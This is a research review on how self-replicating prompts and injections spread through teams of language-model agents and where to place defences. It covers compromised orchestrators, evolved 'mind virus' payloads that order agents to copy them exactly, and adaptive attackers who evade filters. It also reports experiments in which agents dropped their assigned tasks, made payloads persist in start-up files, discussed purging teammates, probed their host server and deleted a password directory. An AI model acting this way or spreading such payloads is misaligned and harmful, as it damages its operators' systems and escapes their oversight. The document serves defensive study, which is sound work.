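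When the attacker controlled three of the five debaters and had them support the same wrong answer, the system got wrong 28.3% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When the attacker controlled the orchestrator, the system got all of them wrong. Every task also involved reading or writing a file without authorization, and the system used 181% of its normal number of tokens, the units of text that models process. The experiment's design almost guaranteed the wrong answers, because the attacker's instructions told the orchestrator to ignore the debate. The result shows how much damage a compromised orchestrator can do, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed in compromising one.

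An honest orchestrator can filter out some attacks on its workers, but not all. In one example, three of five debaters had read forged documents that named the wrong person, but the orchestrator compared the evidence and chose the answer of the other two. In another, the user had asked only for a change of address, but an injection in a shared file led the agents to an unpaid bill. Two of the five debaters recommended paying it at first, and all five recommended it after the debate. The orchestrator then sent the money. A single agent given the same task read the bill but paid nothing. The recommendation to pay spread, but the injection did not copy itself, and every agent could read the original file.

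The colluding debaters had considerably less influence with newer models. They changed 6.9% of the correct answers when GPT-5 was both orchestrator and debaters, and 3.3% when GPT-6 Astra was. These results are hard to reconcile with Bappy and colleagues' conclusion that an attack's success depends far more on the system's structure than on the model. Their study compared only three models, which may have been too similar to reveal a large difference.

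Central coordination also has advantages. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of four agents on ten older models. Injections in tool results or other outside content succeeded 27.4% of the time in teams with an orchestrator, compared with 56.4% when the agents took turns in a fixed order. But the orchestrated teams rarely refused. In 69% of cases they showed an intent to carry out the malicious task but failed to complete it, so a more capable model with the same intent might succeed more often. When the injection was in the user's own request, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time in both kinds of team. These attacks, too, misled agents without replicating.

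Kavathekar and colleagues call the orchestrator a single point of failure, and hardening it can add another way for it to fail. If a filter wrongly blocks the orchestrator, all the work may stop, whereas wrongly blocking a worker loses only one result. A second orchestrator could keep the team running, but operators would have to protect it too. They can also limit what the orchestrator can do. In MADBench it could send money and write files itself, but an orchestrator that only assigns tasks would need neither ability.

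### Refusing a payload and still forwarding it

In the network model, immunization prevents both infection and transmission. The main difference in practice is that an actual orchestrator can refuse a payload and still forward it word for word. For example, if a researcher agent returns a report that contains a self-replicating prompt, the orchestrator may recognize that the report is not a source of instructions and ignore the prompt, but still paste the report into the writer agent's task.

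An orchestrator can sustain an outbreak just by forwarding the payload, even if it never obeys it. In the earlier team of one orchestrator and 20 workers, suppose the orchestrator quotes each worker's result to two others. If every infected worker includes the payload in its result and each reader adopts it half the time, the reproduction number is one. If the orchestrator quotes each result to three workers instead, the number rises to 1.5, and the outbreak can grow until few healthy workers remain. A monitor that checks only whether the orchestrator misbehaves would not detect this spread.

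*BlindGuard* (2025), a study of defences that detect compromised agents, describes this route in teams with a central agent. If the defence misses a compromised outer agent, that agent can send misleading content to the central agent, which passes it to all the others. In Bappy and colleagues' tests, injected content from web pages and false worker responses typically passed through four to six handoffs. The system rarely recovered. When the attack came from a web page, fewer than 10% of compromised runs ended correctly with each of the three models, even though two reviewers, a summarizer and a final checker came after the agents that did the work.

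The next agent may also be less cautious about forwarded text than about the original. To test this, Wu and colleagues used a modified version of the model Qwen-27B to write fragments of an agent's unfinished work, including its reasoning and a harmful action it was about to take. They placed a fragment in another agent's history and told that agent to continue. Across 20 scenarios and four model configurations, the agents carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. The rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when a user asked directly for the same harmful result.

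An orchestrator that hands a half-finished job to a new worker could create the same situation without endorsing any of it. However, Wu and colleagues inserted the fragments as the agent's own earlier work, and a message from an orchestrator might have a different effect. They tested a single handoff and did not show a self-sustaining outbreak.

None of these tests measured how often an orchestrator refuses a payload but forwards it anyway. In principle, a tester could easily measure this by putting a harmless marked instruction in a worker's result. The tester would then record separately whether the orchestrator follows the instruction and, more importantly for containment, whether the marked text appears in its next messages.

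### What it costs to clean the forwarded text

Whether hardening the orchestrator stops it from forwarding a malicious prompt depends on the method. Training or a warning in the system prompt may lead the orchestrator to ignore the malicious prompt, but the text remains in its context and can reappear in its messages. A filter that removes the malicious prompt before the orchestrator reads it prevents both infection and forwarding. This difference matters most for agents in the middle of a network, because a worker that sends its results to nobody can't forward anything.

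The orchestrator could rewrite or summarize every result before passing it on. As with AgentWorm, this can break payloads that rely on exact wording, but not those that still work as long as a link survives. OMNI-LEAK also shows that rewriting can help an attacker, since the paraphrase kept the harmful request and removed the wording that would have revealed it. Summarizing also requires generating extra text for each result, and it is unsuitable where the next worker needs the exact text, as with program code or a contract.

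Another option is to filter every message passed between agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested this in a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, using 14 kinds of attack with 50 payloads each. The filter checked each message's format and length and used a small classifier to look for instructions. It reduced the success rate of injections in tool results from 43% to 9.5%, but made no difference to injections in messages between agents, which still succeeded 31% of the time.

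Adding a cryptographic signature and a record of where each message came from reduced that 31% to 2.8%. The signature should help less against forwarding, because an orchestrator that unknowingly passes on a payload signs it like any other message. The record of origin could still help if it shows the next worker that part of the text came from a web page and the worker treats that part only as data.

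The delay was small. The filter added 12 milliseconds to each message between agents and signing added 3, or 225 milliseconds in a 15-message job that normally took 4.8 seconds. False alarms may be a bigger problem. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content, and if that rate applies to each message independently, about 30% of 15-message jobs would have at least one false alarm. Paul and Nandy used older models and a fixed set of payloads, and they warn that attackers who adapt to the defence may succeed more often.

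A second inspection can reduce false alarms. *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used several small models to inspect an agent's output, and a panel of larger models to check it again if any small model flagged it. The small models alone wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of harmless outputs, and the panel reduced this to 2% to 3%. Because the panel ran only on flagged outputs, the whole defence added about 14% to the running time when there was no attack.

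Checking before each risky action can make tasks take much longer. In tests by Mao and colleagues, a compulsory check raised the average time per task in the OpenCode harness from 153 to 341 seconds, though it improved six of their eight measures of vulnerability. In the OpenClaw harness, it made six of the eight worse, apparently because few of the workers' safer responses reached the orchestrator.

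The operator can also cut connections during an attack. According to *BlindGuard*, removing a compromised agent's outgoing connections stopped it from redistributing content. When the agent is a worker, the team loses only that worker's output. But an orchestrator without outgoing connections can no longer assign tasks, so isolating it would also stop the team's work.

### The missing comparison

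No published experiment appears to compare random, targeted and acquaintance hardening on language-model agents. Arguments for choosing one over another are still based on network models and tests of related questions.

MAS-Shield has the closest experiment, which compares auditing random agents with auditing the most central ones. The system had six workers, one of them malicious, and answered commonsense questions using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Targeted auditing covered the top 30% of workers, ranked by a combination of their number of connections, their betweenness and their closeness to the others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under attack.

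| Layout | No audit | Random agents | Most central agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub-and-spoke | 68.7 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Tree | 65.3 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| Chain | 67.9 | 87.7 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| Ring | 65.4 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.4 |
| Mesh | 68.8 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.4 |

As the network models predict, targeting helped most in the hub-and-spoke layout, where it did almost as well as auditing everyone, and made almost no difference in the ring and the mesh, where every agent has the same number of connections. Random auditing did surprisingly well even in the hub-and-spoke layout, recovering about 17 of the 23 percentage points lost to the attack. One reason may be that the team is small. If the audit covers two of six workers, a random choice includes the central one a third of the time.

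However, the malicious worker gave wrong or disruptive answers and did not send out a self-replicating prompt. Auditing also differs from hardening because it inspects what an agent has written but leaves the agent as easy to fool as before. That may be an advantage for containment, since auditing the orchestrator's output could catch a payload the orchestrator had merely forwarded.

Peigné and colleagues tested malicious prompts that spread over several steps, but they protected every agent rather than only the orchestrator. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the set-up as a simulated chemical laboratory run by seven agents, where a successful attack could cause an explosion. The defence gave each agent a false memory of safely refusing a malicious prompt. This raised the share of runs without an explosion from 76.7% to 83.3%, or to 90% if the agents also remembered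 warning their peers. The agents accepted harmless but unusual requests about as often as before. A direct test of targeting would give the same memories only to the best-connected agent in some runs and only to a random agent in others.

A full comparison would harden the same number of agents under each strategy, release a self-replicating prompt into the same network many times, and count the infections. It would need to record both whether agents obey the prompt and whether they forward it. The network would also need to be larger than one team, because with a single orchestrator and 20 workers, acquaintance hardening nearly always selects the orchestrator and would be almost impossible to distinguish from targeting.

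## Which agents or channels should be protected first?

The best-connected agents are usually a good first choice. But counting connections alone can miss an agent that links two otherwise separate teams, or a channel from one agent to another that carries information available nowhere else. Network scientists have developed rankings that outperform connection counts on many networks. A recent method also ranks the channels between language-model agents, though nobody appears to have tested it with self-replicating prompts.

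### A bridge can matter more than a hub

Suppose there are two teams of ten agents. In each team, an orchestrator exchanges messages with nine workers, and the workers also pass drafts around a ring. A separate liaison agent exchanges messages with one worker from each team. Each orchestrator has nine connections and the liaison has two.

Immunizing one orchestrator leaves the other 20 agents connected, because the workers can still reach each other around the ring. Immunizing the liaison splits the other 20 into two groups of ten, so a payload that starts in one team cannot reach the other. The liaison is also the more important agent by betweenness. The shortest paths for 100 of the 190 pairs of other agents run through it, compared with about 78 for each orchestrator.

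Protecting the orchestrators is the better choice, however, against a payload that often fails to spread, because it needs the many contacts around an orchestrator to survive. By the 1/Λ estimate, the SIS threshold of this network is about 0.24. Immunizing the liaison leaves the threshold unchanged, while immunizing both orchestrators raises it to about 0.45. At a spreading rate of 0.3, protecting the orchestrators would therefore end the infection, while protecting the liaison might only confine it to one team. Degree is the better guide to whether a weak payload can persist, while betweenness is more useful for judging how far a strong one can travel.

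### The best set is not the set of best individuals

Protecting one agent changes how much the others matter. If two agents each link the same two teams, protecting one achieves little unless the defender also protects the other. A simple solution is to recalculate every agent's degree or betweenness after protecting each one, then protect the agent that now scores highest.

Schneider, Mihaljev and Herrmann (2011), in *Inverse targeting*, instead start with every node immune and make nodes susceptible again one at a time. At each step they choose the node that adds least to the largest connected group of susceptible nodes, breaking ties in favor of the node with the fewest links to nodes that are still immune. The nodes left until last hold the network together, so a defender should immunize those first.

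Schneider and colleagues compared inverse targeting with recalculated degree by adding up the size of the largest susceptible group over the whole course of immunization. By this measure, inverse targeting was 11% to 14% better on three kinds of model network, 16% better on a network of physicists who had worked together, and 33% better on a map of the Internet. It also needed 37% fewer immune nodes to break up the Internet map. Among the model networks, the strategies differed least on the scale-free ones, probably because counting connections already finds most of the important nodes there.

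Recalculated betweenness needed about as few immune nodes as inverse targeting to break up the model networks. But on a sparse network, its computing time grows with the cube of the number of nodes, compared with the square for inverse targeting. This doesn't matter for a team of 20 agents, but it makes recalculated betweenness too slow for a population the size of Moltbook's.

Another method, equal graph partitioning, uses a fixed number of immune nodes to make the largest remaining group as small as possible. According to Schneider and colleagues, it beats choosing nodes by degree or betweenness when the defender knows the budget in advance. It is less suitable if the budget grows later, because the best set of 20 nodes may not include the best set of ten. Inverse targeting produces a single ordered list, so it would suit an operator who expects to add filters over time.

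*Group centrality in optimal and suboptimal vaccination for epidemic models in contact networks* (Cerdeira, Chalub and Hansen, 2025) gives a small example of why a defender should choose the nodes to protect as a set. The network has two groups of five nodes, and all the nodes within a group are connected to each other. A direct link joins a node in one group to a node in the other, and a chain of three extra nodes joins a different pair. The two nodes with the highest betweenness are the ends of the direct link. Immunizing both is redundant because either one alone would cut that link, and the 11 remaining nodes stay connected through the chain. Immunizing one end of the direct link and the node where the chain meets the other group cuts both routes and leaves groups of seven and four.

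In a study of SIR epidemics, the betweenness of a whole set of nodes worked best for finding sets worth vaccinating. Another measure, GED-Walk, was better at estimating the effect of vaccinating a set chosen for other reasons. It counts every route through the set, including roundabout ones, and gives shorter routes more weight. GED-Walk could help an operator who must first harden the agents that can spend money, for example, and wants to know how much this would also slow contagion.

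### Ranking channels by what they carry

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison designed *MESA* to help operators decide where to put a limited number of filters. Its ranking of channels combines eight measurements. Six come from the map of the team:

- the channel's betweenness
- whether it is the only route between the two agents
- how long the detour would be without it
- three counts of the connections that the agents at its two ends have.

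The other two measurements come from test runs on ordinary tasks, one set with the channel removed and the other with its messages replaced by filler that contains no information. A channel scores higher if the team then gets more tasks wrong. MESA converts each measurement into a rank within the team and averages the eight ranks. It doesn't need data from past attacks, and a version with weights fitted to such data did slightly worse on layouts and models not used in the fitting.

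The researchers tested the ranking by having a language model rewrite the messages on one channel at a time. An attack counted as successful if it changed the team's final answer from right to wrong. The main test used a customer-service team that decided on refunds, exchanges and warranty claims. In one case, a false report from the database agent led the team to approve a request it should have denied.

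The worst 20% of channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks. An operator who could protect only 10% of the channels would cover 33.9% of successful attacks by following MESA's ranking, 16.9% by using the six map measurements alone and 15.5% by choosing at random. Even a perfect ranking, made with hindsight, would cover only 39.6%. These teams had between 4 and 14 channels, so protecting 10% meant protecting one channel, or two in the largest team.

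The map alone was barely better than chance, probably because the formula combines its six measurements into the same score for every channel in two of the five layouts tested, the pure hub-and-spoke team and the ring. In the hub-and-spoke team, this happens because the orchestrator's incoming and outgoing channels mirror each other. A map can therefore show that the orchestrator is central without showing which of its channels most needs a filter. Test runs can show this, but with eight channels and 20 practice tasks, removing and blanking each channel in turn requires 320 extra runs, and the operator has to repeat them when the team changes.

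The researchers then added a real filter, which checked whether each message agreed with the receiver's other evidence and replaced it with a neutral placeholder if it did not.

| Channels checked | Attacks prevented | 95% interval | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% in MESA's ranking | 32.2% | 21% to 44% | 93.3% |
| Random 20% | 14.0% | 0% to 29% | 97.4% |
| All | 34.0% | 16% to 54% | 90.9% |

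Checking a well-chosen fifth of the channels worked almost as well as checking all of them and took less than a quarter as many inspections. The intervals are wide and overlap because the test covered only ten combinations of model and layout. The filter missed about two-thirds of attacks even when it checked every message, so a better filter might have helped more than a better ranking. It also flagged about 14% of harmless messages, which explains why accuracy fell as it checked more of the important channels.

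### Why MESA treats well-connected agents as safer

*MESA* lowers a channel's score if the agents at its ends have many connections, whereas the epidemic models treat those agents as the most dangerous. They differ because *MESA* studies false information. An agent that reads five reports can compare a false one with the other four, which an agent that reads only one report cannot do.

Extra connections don't protect an agent from a self-replicating prompt in the same way. Four clean messages may do nothing to cancel a malicious instruction in the fifth, and each additional infected sender creates another chance of infection. A defender using MESA against contagion should probably drop the three connection counts or reverse their effect.

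The test runs would also need to change. Blanking a channel shows how much the team's answers depend on it, but a payload can travel in a message that contributes nothing to the answer. A more relevant test would put the harmless marked instruction described earlier into each channel and count how many agents repeat it.

MESA also adds little where agents share the same information. In software-engineering teams, where every agent saw the full task, its ranking covered only 1.2 percentage points more of the successful attacks than random choice. The researchers also tested random networks of seven agents, including a Barabási-Albert network with hubs. On these networks, the correlation between MESA's scores and the actual damage averaged 0.19, and most individual results were indistinguishable from zero. The method has therefore not yet worked on the kind of network that the theory of protecting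 hubs was developed for, though seven agents are too few to say much about large networks.

An operator can also consider which channels an attacker can reach. Corrupted messages between internal agents did the most damage in these tests, changing the answer about 70% of the time in the ring, but corrupting them directly requires access to the internal network or control of an internal agent. Attacks through channels that an outsider could influence with a customer message or a database record succeeded less often, 5% to 18% of the time. When the attacker could use only these channels, protecting the top-ranked one reduced the attack success rate in the hub-and-spoke team from 16.3% to 10.4%, but made no difference in the ring or the mesh.

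This distinction is less useful against contagion. A self-replicating prompt that enters through a customer message makes an internal agent send the next copy, so the attacker can reach internal channels after the first infection.

### Studies disagree about the most vulnerable layout

Studies disagree about which layout is most vulnerable, so the evidence does not support a rule that an operator with many teams should start with those that use a particular layout. In customer service, *MESA* found the chain the most vulnerable, with about 35% of attacks on its channels succeeding, and the mesh the least, with about 10%. The earlier *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found the chain the safest.

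Yu and colleagues put one attacker among six agents running GPT-4o-mini. Every agent answered the same true-or-false questions, read its neighbours' answers and reasons, and revised its own answer over ten rounds, while the attacker kept arguing for a wrong one. The table shows the average accuracy of the five honest agents. The last column is a rough calculation of the share of their reading that came directly from the attacker, based on the attacker's position in each layout, which is inferred from the paper's reported centrality values.

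| Layout | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after ten rounds | Attacker's share of messages read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5% | 84.2% | 10% |
| Mesh | 94.1% | 80.4% | 20% |
| Ring | 93.9% | 78.2% | 20% |
| Tree | 93.9% | 75.0% | 17% |
| "Star" | 95.0% | 66.8% | 33% |

The chain did best largely because the attacker was at one end and had a single neighbour. In the star, the attacker was at the centre, where every honest agent read its messages. Judging by the reported values, the star's outer agents were also linked in a ring, so this was not a pure hub-and-spoke team. The mesh, the densest layout, came second of the five and finished with the highest accuracy on mathematics problems, although *Topology Matters* (2025) summarizes NetSafe as showing that more densely linked networks are easier to compromise.

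*MESA* and NetSafe reach opposite results for the chain because their attacks differed, although *MESA* describes its results as consistent with NetSafe's. The MESA researchers corrupted each channel of the chain in turn and looked only at the final answer. Each agent held different information, so a false message could reach the end without being contradicted. In NetSafe, Yu and colleagues gave every agent the same question, kept the attacker at one end and averaged the accuracy of all the honest agents, most of which were far from it. A chain therefore keeps a persistent attacker far from most agents, but it is bad at correcting a false report that the final decision depends on.

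*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) separates the effect of the attacker's position from that of the layout. In teams of six agents, an attacker succeeded 65% of the time at the centre of a star, 24% at its edge, and 33% in a mesh. If the attacker were equally likely to be any agent in the star, the average would be about 31%, almost the same as in the mesh. The star is dangerous mainly when the attacker controls its centre. This supports protecting the orchestrator, but not the idea that teams with an orchestrator are inherently less safe.

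In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), false claims spread least in rings and most in scale-free networks, where hubs passed them on to large parts of the network. This is closer to what the epidemic theory predicts. The model also matters. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) reports that the riskiest layout was the star for agents running Qwen3-VL and the mesh for those running Llama 70B. With GPT-5.4, harmful outcomes stayed at or below 3% in every layout. An operator with a mixture of models might therefore gain more by replacing the weakest one than by changing the layout.

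### Choosing by role as well as position

An agent's position in the network doesn't show what it can do. A worker with one connection might be able to send payments even if an agent with ten can only write summaries. In *MASTER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model rank agents by both role and position. A monitoring agent then checked the more important ones more often and issued a warning when it saw risky behaviour.

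The tests used teams of five GPT-4o agents. The attack first told the agents to adopt a malicious character, then activated it with a code phrase. After eight rounds, the attack had succeeded in 77.1% of cases without a defence and 9.0% with monitoring. Zhu and colleagues did not compare this monitoring with checking every agent equally often or choosing agents at random, so the benefit of the ranking itself is unknown. A simpler defence, which added warnings suited to the team's line of work to every agent's system prompt, did slightly better, reducing the success rate to 6.5% without monitoring.

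The attack spread from agent to agent, but the prompt did not replicate itself. Once a neighbour had responded, the software gave the next agent the attack text as part of its task, so no agent had to copy it. The attack always began with the same agent, which in the hierarchy was connected to all the others. This probably helps explain why the hierarchy was the most vulnerable layout on average and the chain the least.

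Role and position may be most useful for deciding what kind of protection each agent needs. An agent whose output many others read needs a filter on that output, even if it has no dangerous tools, while an agent that can send payments needs limits on those payments, even if no other agent reads its output. A single ranking of both concerns could put a well-connected summarizer with no dangerous tools below a payment agent that could never spread a payload.

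### If the attacker knows the defender's choice

A defender who always protects the highest-ranked channels is predictable. *MESA* tested how much this matters in chains, rings and hub-and-spoke teams. The defender protected two channels and the attacker corrupted three, so at least one attacked channel was always unprotected. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded. The adaptive attacker knew which channels were protected when the choice was fixed, but when the channels were drawn at random, it knew only the rule for drawing them.

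| Channels protected | Attacker knows only the ranking | Attacker adapts to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top two | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Two drawn from the top three | 11.4% | 58.1% |
| Two drawn from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |
| Two drawn from all channels | 14.7% | 55.0% |

Fixed protection worked well against an attacker who targeted the top-ranked channels but poorly against an adaptive attacker who avoided the protected ones. Protecting two channels drawn at random from the top four was 3.6 percentage points worse than fixed protection against the first attacker and 10.5 points better against the adaptive one. When the researchers always protected the top channel and drew only the other at random, the adaptive attacker still succeeded at least 55% of the time.

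The advantage of drawing from the top four channels is less certain than it appears in the table. The chain had only four channels, so this policy was the same as drawing from all of them, and in the ring it left out just one. Most of the difference between 47.8% and 55.0% must therefore come from the hub-and-spoke team or from chance. Chance is a possible cause because each policy had only three random draws per combination of model and layout.

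Secrecy also matters less once a self-replicating prompt is inside the system. The attacker doesn't have to guess which channels are unprotected, because infected agents send the payload along every channel they use. Random protection could still help reveal a payload that persists from one run to the next. If the defender checks a given channel in half of all runs, a payload that uses it every time has about a 3% chance of going unchecked for five runs in a row. Under fixed protection, a payload on an unprotected channel would never be checked.

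But randomizing whether an orchestrator is protected can lead to more infections. In the earlier team of 21 agents with no shared file, immunizing the orchestrator in only half of the runs would leave an average of about 3.4 infected workers instead of one. Protecting it predictably does no harm in that team, because a payload has no other route between workers.

In a star network tested in *BlindGuard*, the detector flagged the central agent instead of the compromised outer agent, but cutting the central agent's outgoing channels still stopped the attack. In random layouts, a wrong answer could keep spreading along other paths. A defender should therefore always protect an agent or channel that a payload cannot bypass, and choose randomly which routes to protect when several are about equally important.

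## What if a hardened agent can still be infected?

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani assumed that an immunized hub can never be infected. In practice, hardening doesn't block every malicious prompt, and the prompts that get through do the most damage at hubs. A network of a thousand agents can tolerate a small failure rate, provided that the hubs don't all fail against the same payload.

### The threshold when protection leaks

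Let sₖ be the share of their original susceptibility that nodes of degree *k* keep after protection. It is 1 for an unprotected node, 0 for an immune one and 0.1 for one whose protection blocks 90% of infections. Only the infection term of the mean-field equation changes:

dρₖ/dt = −ρₖ + λk sₖ(1 − ρₖ)Θ

The same steps as before then give the threshold

λc = ⟨k⟩ / Σ sₖk²P(k)

Without protection every sₖ is 1, and this is the old formula, ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩.

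In an infinite scale-free network, the hubs contribute an infinite amount to the sum of k²P(k). A leak of 10%, or even 0.1%, multiplies that amount by a fixed number, so it is still infinite. The threshold is therefore zero, as it would be with no protection. Only sₖ = 0 removes the hubs' contribution and leaves the finite part from ordinary nodes.

Tanimoto (2011) derived this result for both SIS and SIR epidemics in *Epidemic spreading with immunization rate on complex networks* and concluded that targeting hubs in scale-free networks is ineffective unless every targeted hub is fully immune. The derivation also covers one-way connections, replacing k² with the product of in-degree and out-degree. On Moltbook, a 90% effective filter on eudaemon_0 alone would cut that agent's contribution to the average of this product from 134 to 13.

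Tanimoto's conclusion is strictly true only for networks of unlimited size, and it is too pessimistic for real ones. In a Barabási-Albert network of a million nodes with *m* = 3, protecting the best-connected 7% raises the threshold from 0.048 to 0.25 if the protection is perfect and to 0.18 if it is 90% effective. The hubs' contribution grows so slowly with network size that the network would need about five trillion nodes before a 10% leak halved the threshold that perfect protection gives. If γ is lower, leaks substantially reduce the threshold in smaller networks.

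### A network of 1,000 agents

Suppose 10 agents out of 1,000 are hubs with 100 connections each, and the other 990 have four connections each. The leaky formula gives these thresholds:

| Protected agents | Effectiveness | Epidemic threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.043 |
| The 10 hubs | 50% | 0.075 |
| The 10 hubs | 90% | 0.192 |
| The 10 hubs | 100% | 0.313 |
| All 1,000 | 90% | 0.428 |

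(The earlier example with the same mix of agents gave 0.29 for perfect protection, because that calculation deleted the hubs' connections and recounted everyone's degree. The leaky formula leaves all connections in place.)

At a spreading rate of 0.25, protecting the hubs would end the epidemic only if the protection were at least 96% effective.

As Tanimoto points out, if a measure is equally effective everywhere, giving it to every agent is always at least as good as giving it only to hubs. But here it costs a hundred times as much. Protecting the ten hubs first raises the threshold by about 0.15, and protecting the remaining 990 agents adds another 0.24, so protecting a hub raises it about 60 times as much, on average, as protecting an ordinary agent. Targeting hubs therefore makes sense when protection is expensive for each agent, as with a second model that reads every message or a person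 who approves actions, or when checks interfere with the work, as the filter in the *MESA* tests did.

A measure that is easy to deploy should go to every agent. Giving all 1,000 agents protection that is 86% effective raises the threshold as much as making ten hubs perfectly immune. An operator can also combine the two approaches. Suppose a line in every system prompt halves each agent's susceptibility, and the ten hubs also get a 90% effective filter that fails independently of the prompt. With only ten filters to run instead of 1,000, the operator gets a threshold of 0.384, close to the 0.428 from giving every agent 90% protection.

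The formula assumes that a hardened agent, once infected, spreads the payload as readily as any other. A second filter on a hub's outgoing messages would reduce that spread. If the incoming and outgoing filters each stop 90% of payloads independently, the hubs contribute 1% of their original amount and the threshold is 0.295. The outgoing filter also catches payloads that the hub relays without being infected, which sₖ leaves out.

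### The same average, very different outbreaks

A "90% effective" defence could block nine in ten attempts on every hub, or it could make nine in ten hubs immune and leave the tenth exposed. Tanimoto shows that the threshold is the same in both cases. Above that threshold, the two cases produce outbreaks of different sizes. Solving Tanimoto's SIR equations for the 1,000 agents at a spreading rate of 0.25 gives roughly these results. The last two rows add a defence whose failures depend on the payload.

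| Protection of the 10 hubs | Agents infected in the outbreak |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Each attempt has a 10% chance of success | 31% |
| Nine hubs are immune and one is unprotected | 7% |
| All hubs resist nine payloads in ten: one of those nine | No large outbreak |
| All hubs resist nine payloads in ten: the tenth | 42% |

If a filter gives each infection attempt a 10% chance of success, a hub with 100 connections is as exposed as an unprotected agent with ten. About 60% of the hubs are infected during the outbreak, and each can then spread the infection along all 100 of its connections. If nine of the ten hubs are immune instead, only the remaining hub can spread it this way.

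If failure depends on the payload, an attacker with access to the same model can try payloads in private and release one that works. A measured success rate is therefore a poor guide to containment until someone has also tested the defence against an attacker who searches for its weak points.

### Mind viruses in a team of coding agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) reports the most detailed test of a low-effort measure against spreading prompts. It studies "mind viruses", which are ideas and goals that lead any agent adopting them to pass them on. They spread through ordinary messages that persuade the reader, and don't rely on a flaw in the software that delivers those messages.

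In the first set-up, six agents worked on a coding project. They took tasks from a queue, wrote files in a common workspace and could message each other. One of them started with a mind virus in its system prompt and could only send messages. After 30 turns, another language model scored the other agents' memory files from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, which meant the file clearly advocated the idea.

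Papadopoulos and colleagues produced the payloads by having the model Kimi K2.5 rewrite a pool of candidate prompts over several generations, typically nine, and keeping those that spread best. Each payload promoted one of four causes: whale welfare, AI welfare, the supremacy of one country (China, America or Germany) or the supremacy of AI over humans.

The two benign causes spread on most of the models. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. One team of Haiku agents set aside its coding tasks and began designing software to translate whale calls. In a Gemini team infected with AI supremacy, agents changed start-up files so the message would survive and discussed how to purge teammates that had not joined. Seriously harmful actions were rare. The agents went as far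 as sending commands to probe the cloud server hosting them in only one of 20 runs.

In a second layout, the infected agent could contact only one teammate, which could contact all the others. Infection fell sharply because the payload usually failed to get past this intermediate agent. Even an unhardened gateway therefore gave considerable protection by adding a step. But the payloads had evolved in teams where the first agent could message everyone, so they had never been selected to survive a second step. An attacker who knew the layout could select for payloads that do.

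### Chains of agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues did this in their second set-up. Two agents met, exchanged messages for ten turns each and then lost their conversation history, keeping only the files in their own workspaces. One of these files, modelled on OpenClaw, was a "soul file" that the software inserted into the system prompt at every start. If the second agent caught the payload, it then met new agents, and so on down the chain.

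Payloads evolved over two steps could now travel much further. Ideologies survived ten steps, though they often changed as each agent retold the message in its own words. In one chain, a doctrine of American dominance gradually became respect for the computer platform that the agents ran on. The infection rate did not fall when the ideology faded, so payloads kept spreading even as they lost their original content. Evolution solved the attacker's problem of changing messages by producing payloads with instructions to copy them exactly, which makes them self-replicating prompts in the strict sense.

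Four other payloads each contained instructions for an action: advertising a cryptocurrency in a text file, secretly marking files in a code repository, deleting files from a user's home directory, or running an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread among agents running Haiku 4.5 and among those running Gemini 3 Flash. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) describes a run in which Haiku agents deleted a directory containing passwords and a code project after the payload presented the deletion as routine tidying. A payload meant to leak secrets never spread among Haiku agents, despite several attempts to evolve one.

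Agents with the payload in their soul file infected 55% of the agents they met. The rate was 17% for agents that saved it in another file, because they usually failed to mention it at their next start. Since 88% of infected agents used the soul file, the average was about 50%. At that rate, the infection would grow if each infected agent met more than two others. Making every agent's soul file read-only would be another easy measure, though it would stop agents from updating their own instructions.

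Resistance varied by model, and capability did not explain the differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chains, where even the agent that started with the payload deleted it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was highly resistant, but less so when its soul file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku 4.5, so an operator can't assume that the most capable model available is the safest choice for a hub.

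The agent's situation also mattered. Idle agents with an empty soul file were infected most easily. Agents with coding tasks spread the payload less, mostly because they focused on the work and forgot to pass it on. Telling agents their messages came from a social network also lowered infection, because they trusted the messages less.

### A short warning for every agent

Papadopoulos and colleagues then added a paragraph to the soul file of the agents exposed to the payload. It warned them about self-spreading ideas and told them to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on to the next agent. None of the four action payloads spread any further. In many runs, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the payload from its soul file. The warning therefore speeds up recovery as well as preventing infection, and the threshold formula leaves out this effect on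 recovery.

To test whether a payload could beat the one-paragraph warning in each agent's prompt, they ran the evolutionary search against it for 15 generations, using Haiku agents and giving the search full transcripts of the failed attempts. None of the more than 150 payloads it tried spread beyond the first new agent, and the best of them infected that agent only about 5% of the time, roughly a tenth of the average rate without a warning. If the same ratio applied to every agent in the network of 1,000, sₖ would be 0.1 for all of them and the threshold would be 0.428.

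According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, the warning works because every payload that spread well in their tests contained an explicit order to spread. When evolution softened that order to get past the warning, the payload stopped spreading.

A vague bias, at least, can spread between agents without an instruction to pass it on. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used tokens with no apparent connection to a concept to bias one agent towards it. The bias spread through a network of six agents, in two different layouts, weakening but not disappearing. An agent warned about requests to pass something on would find no such request here. But a fading preference is far less useful to an attacker than an instruction that arrives intact.

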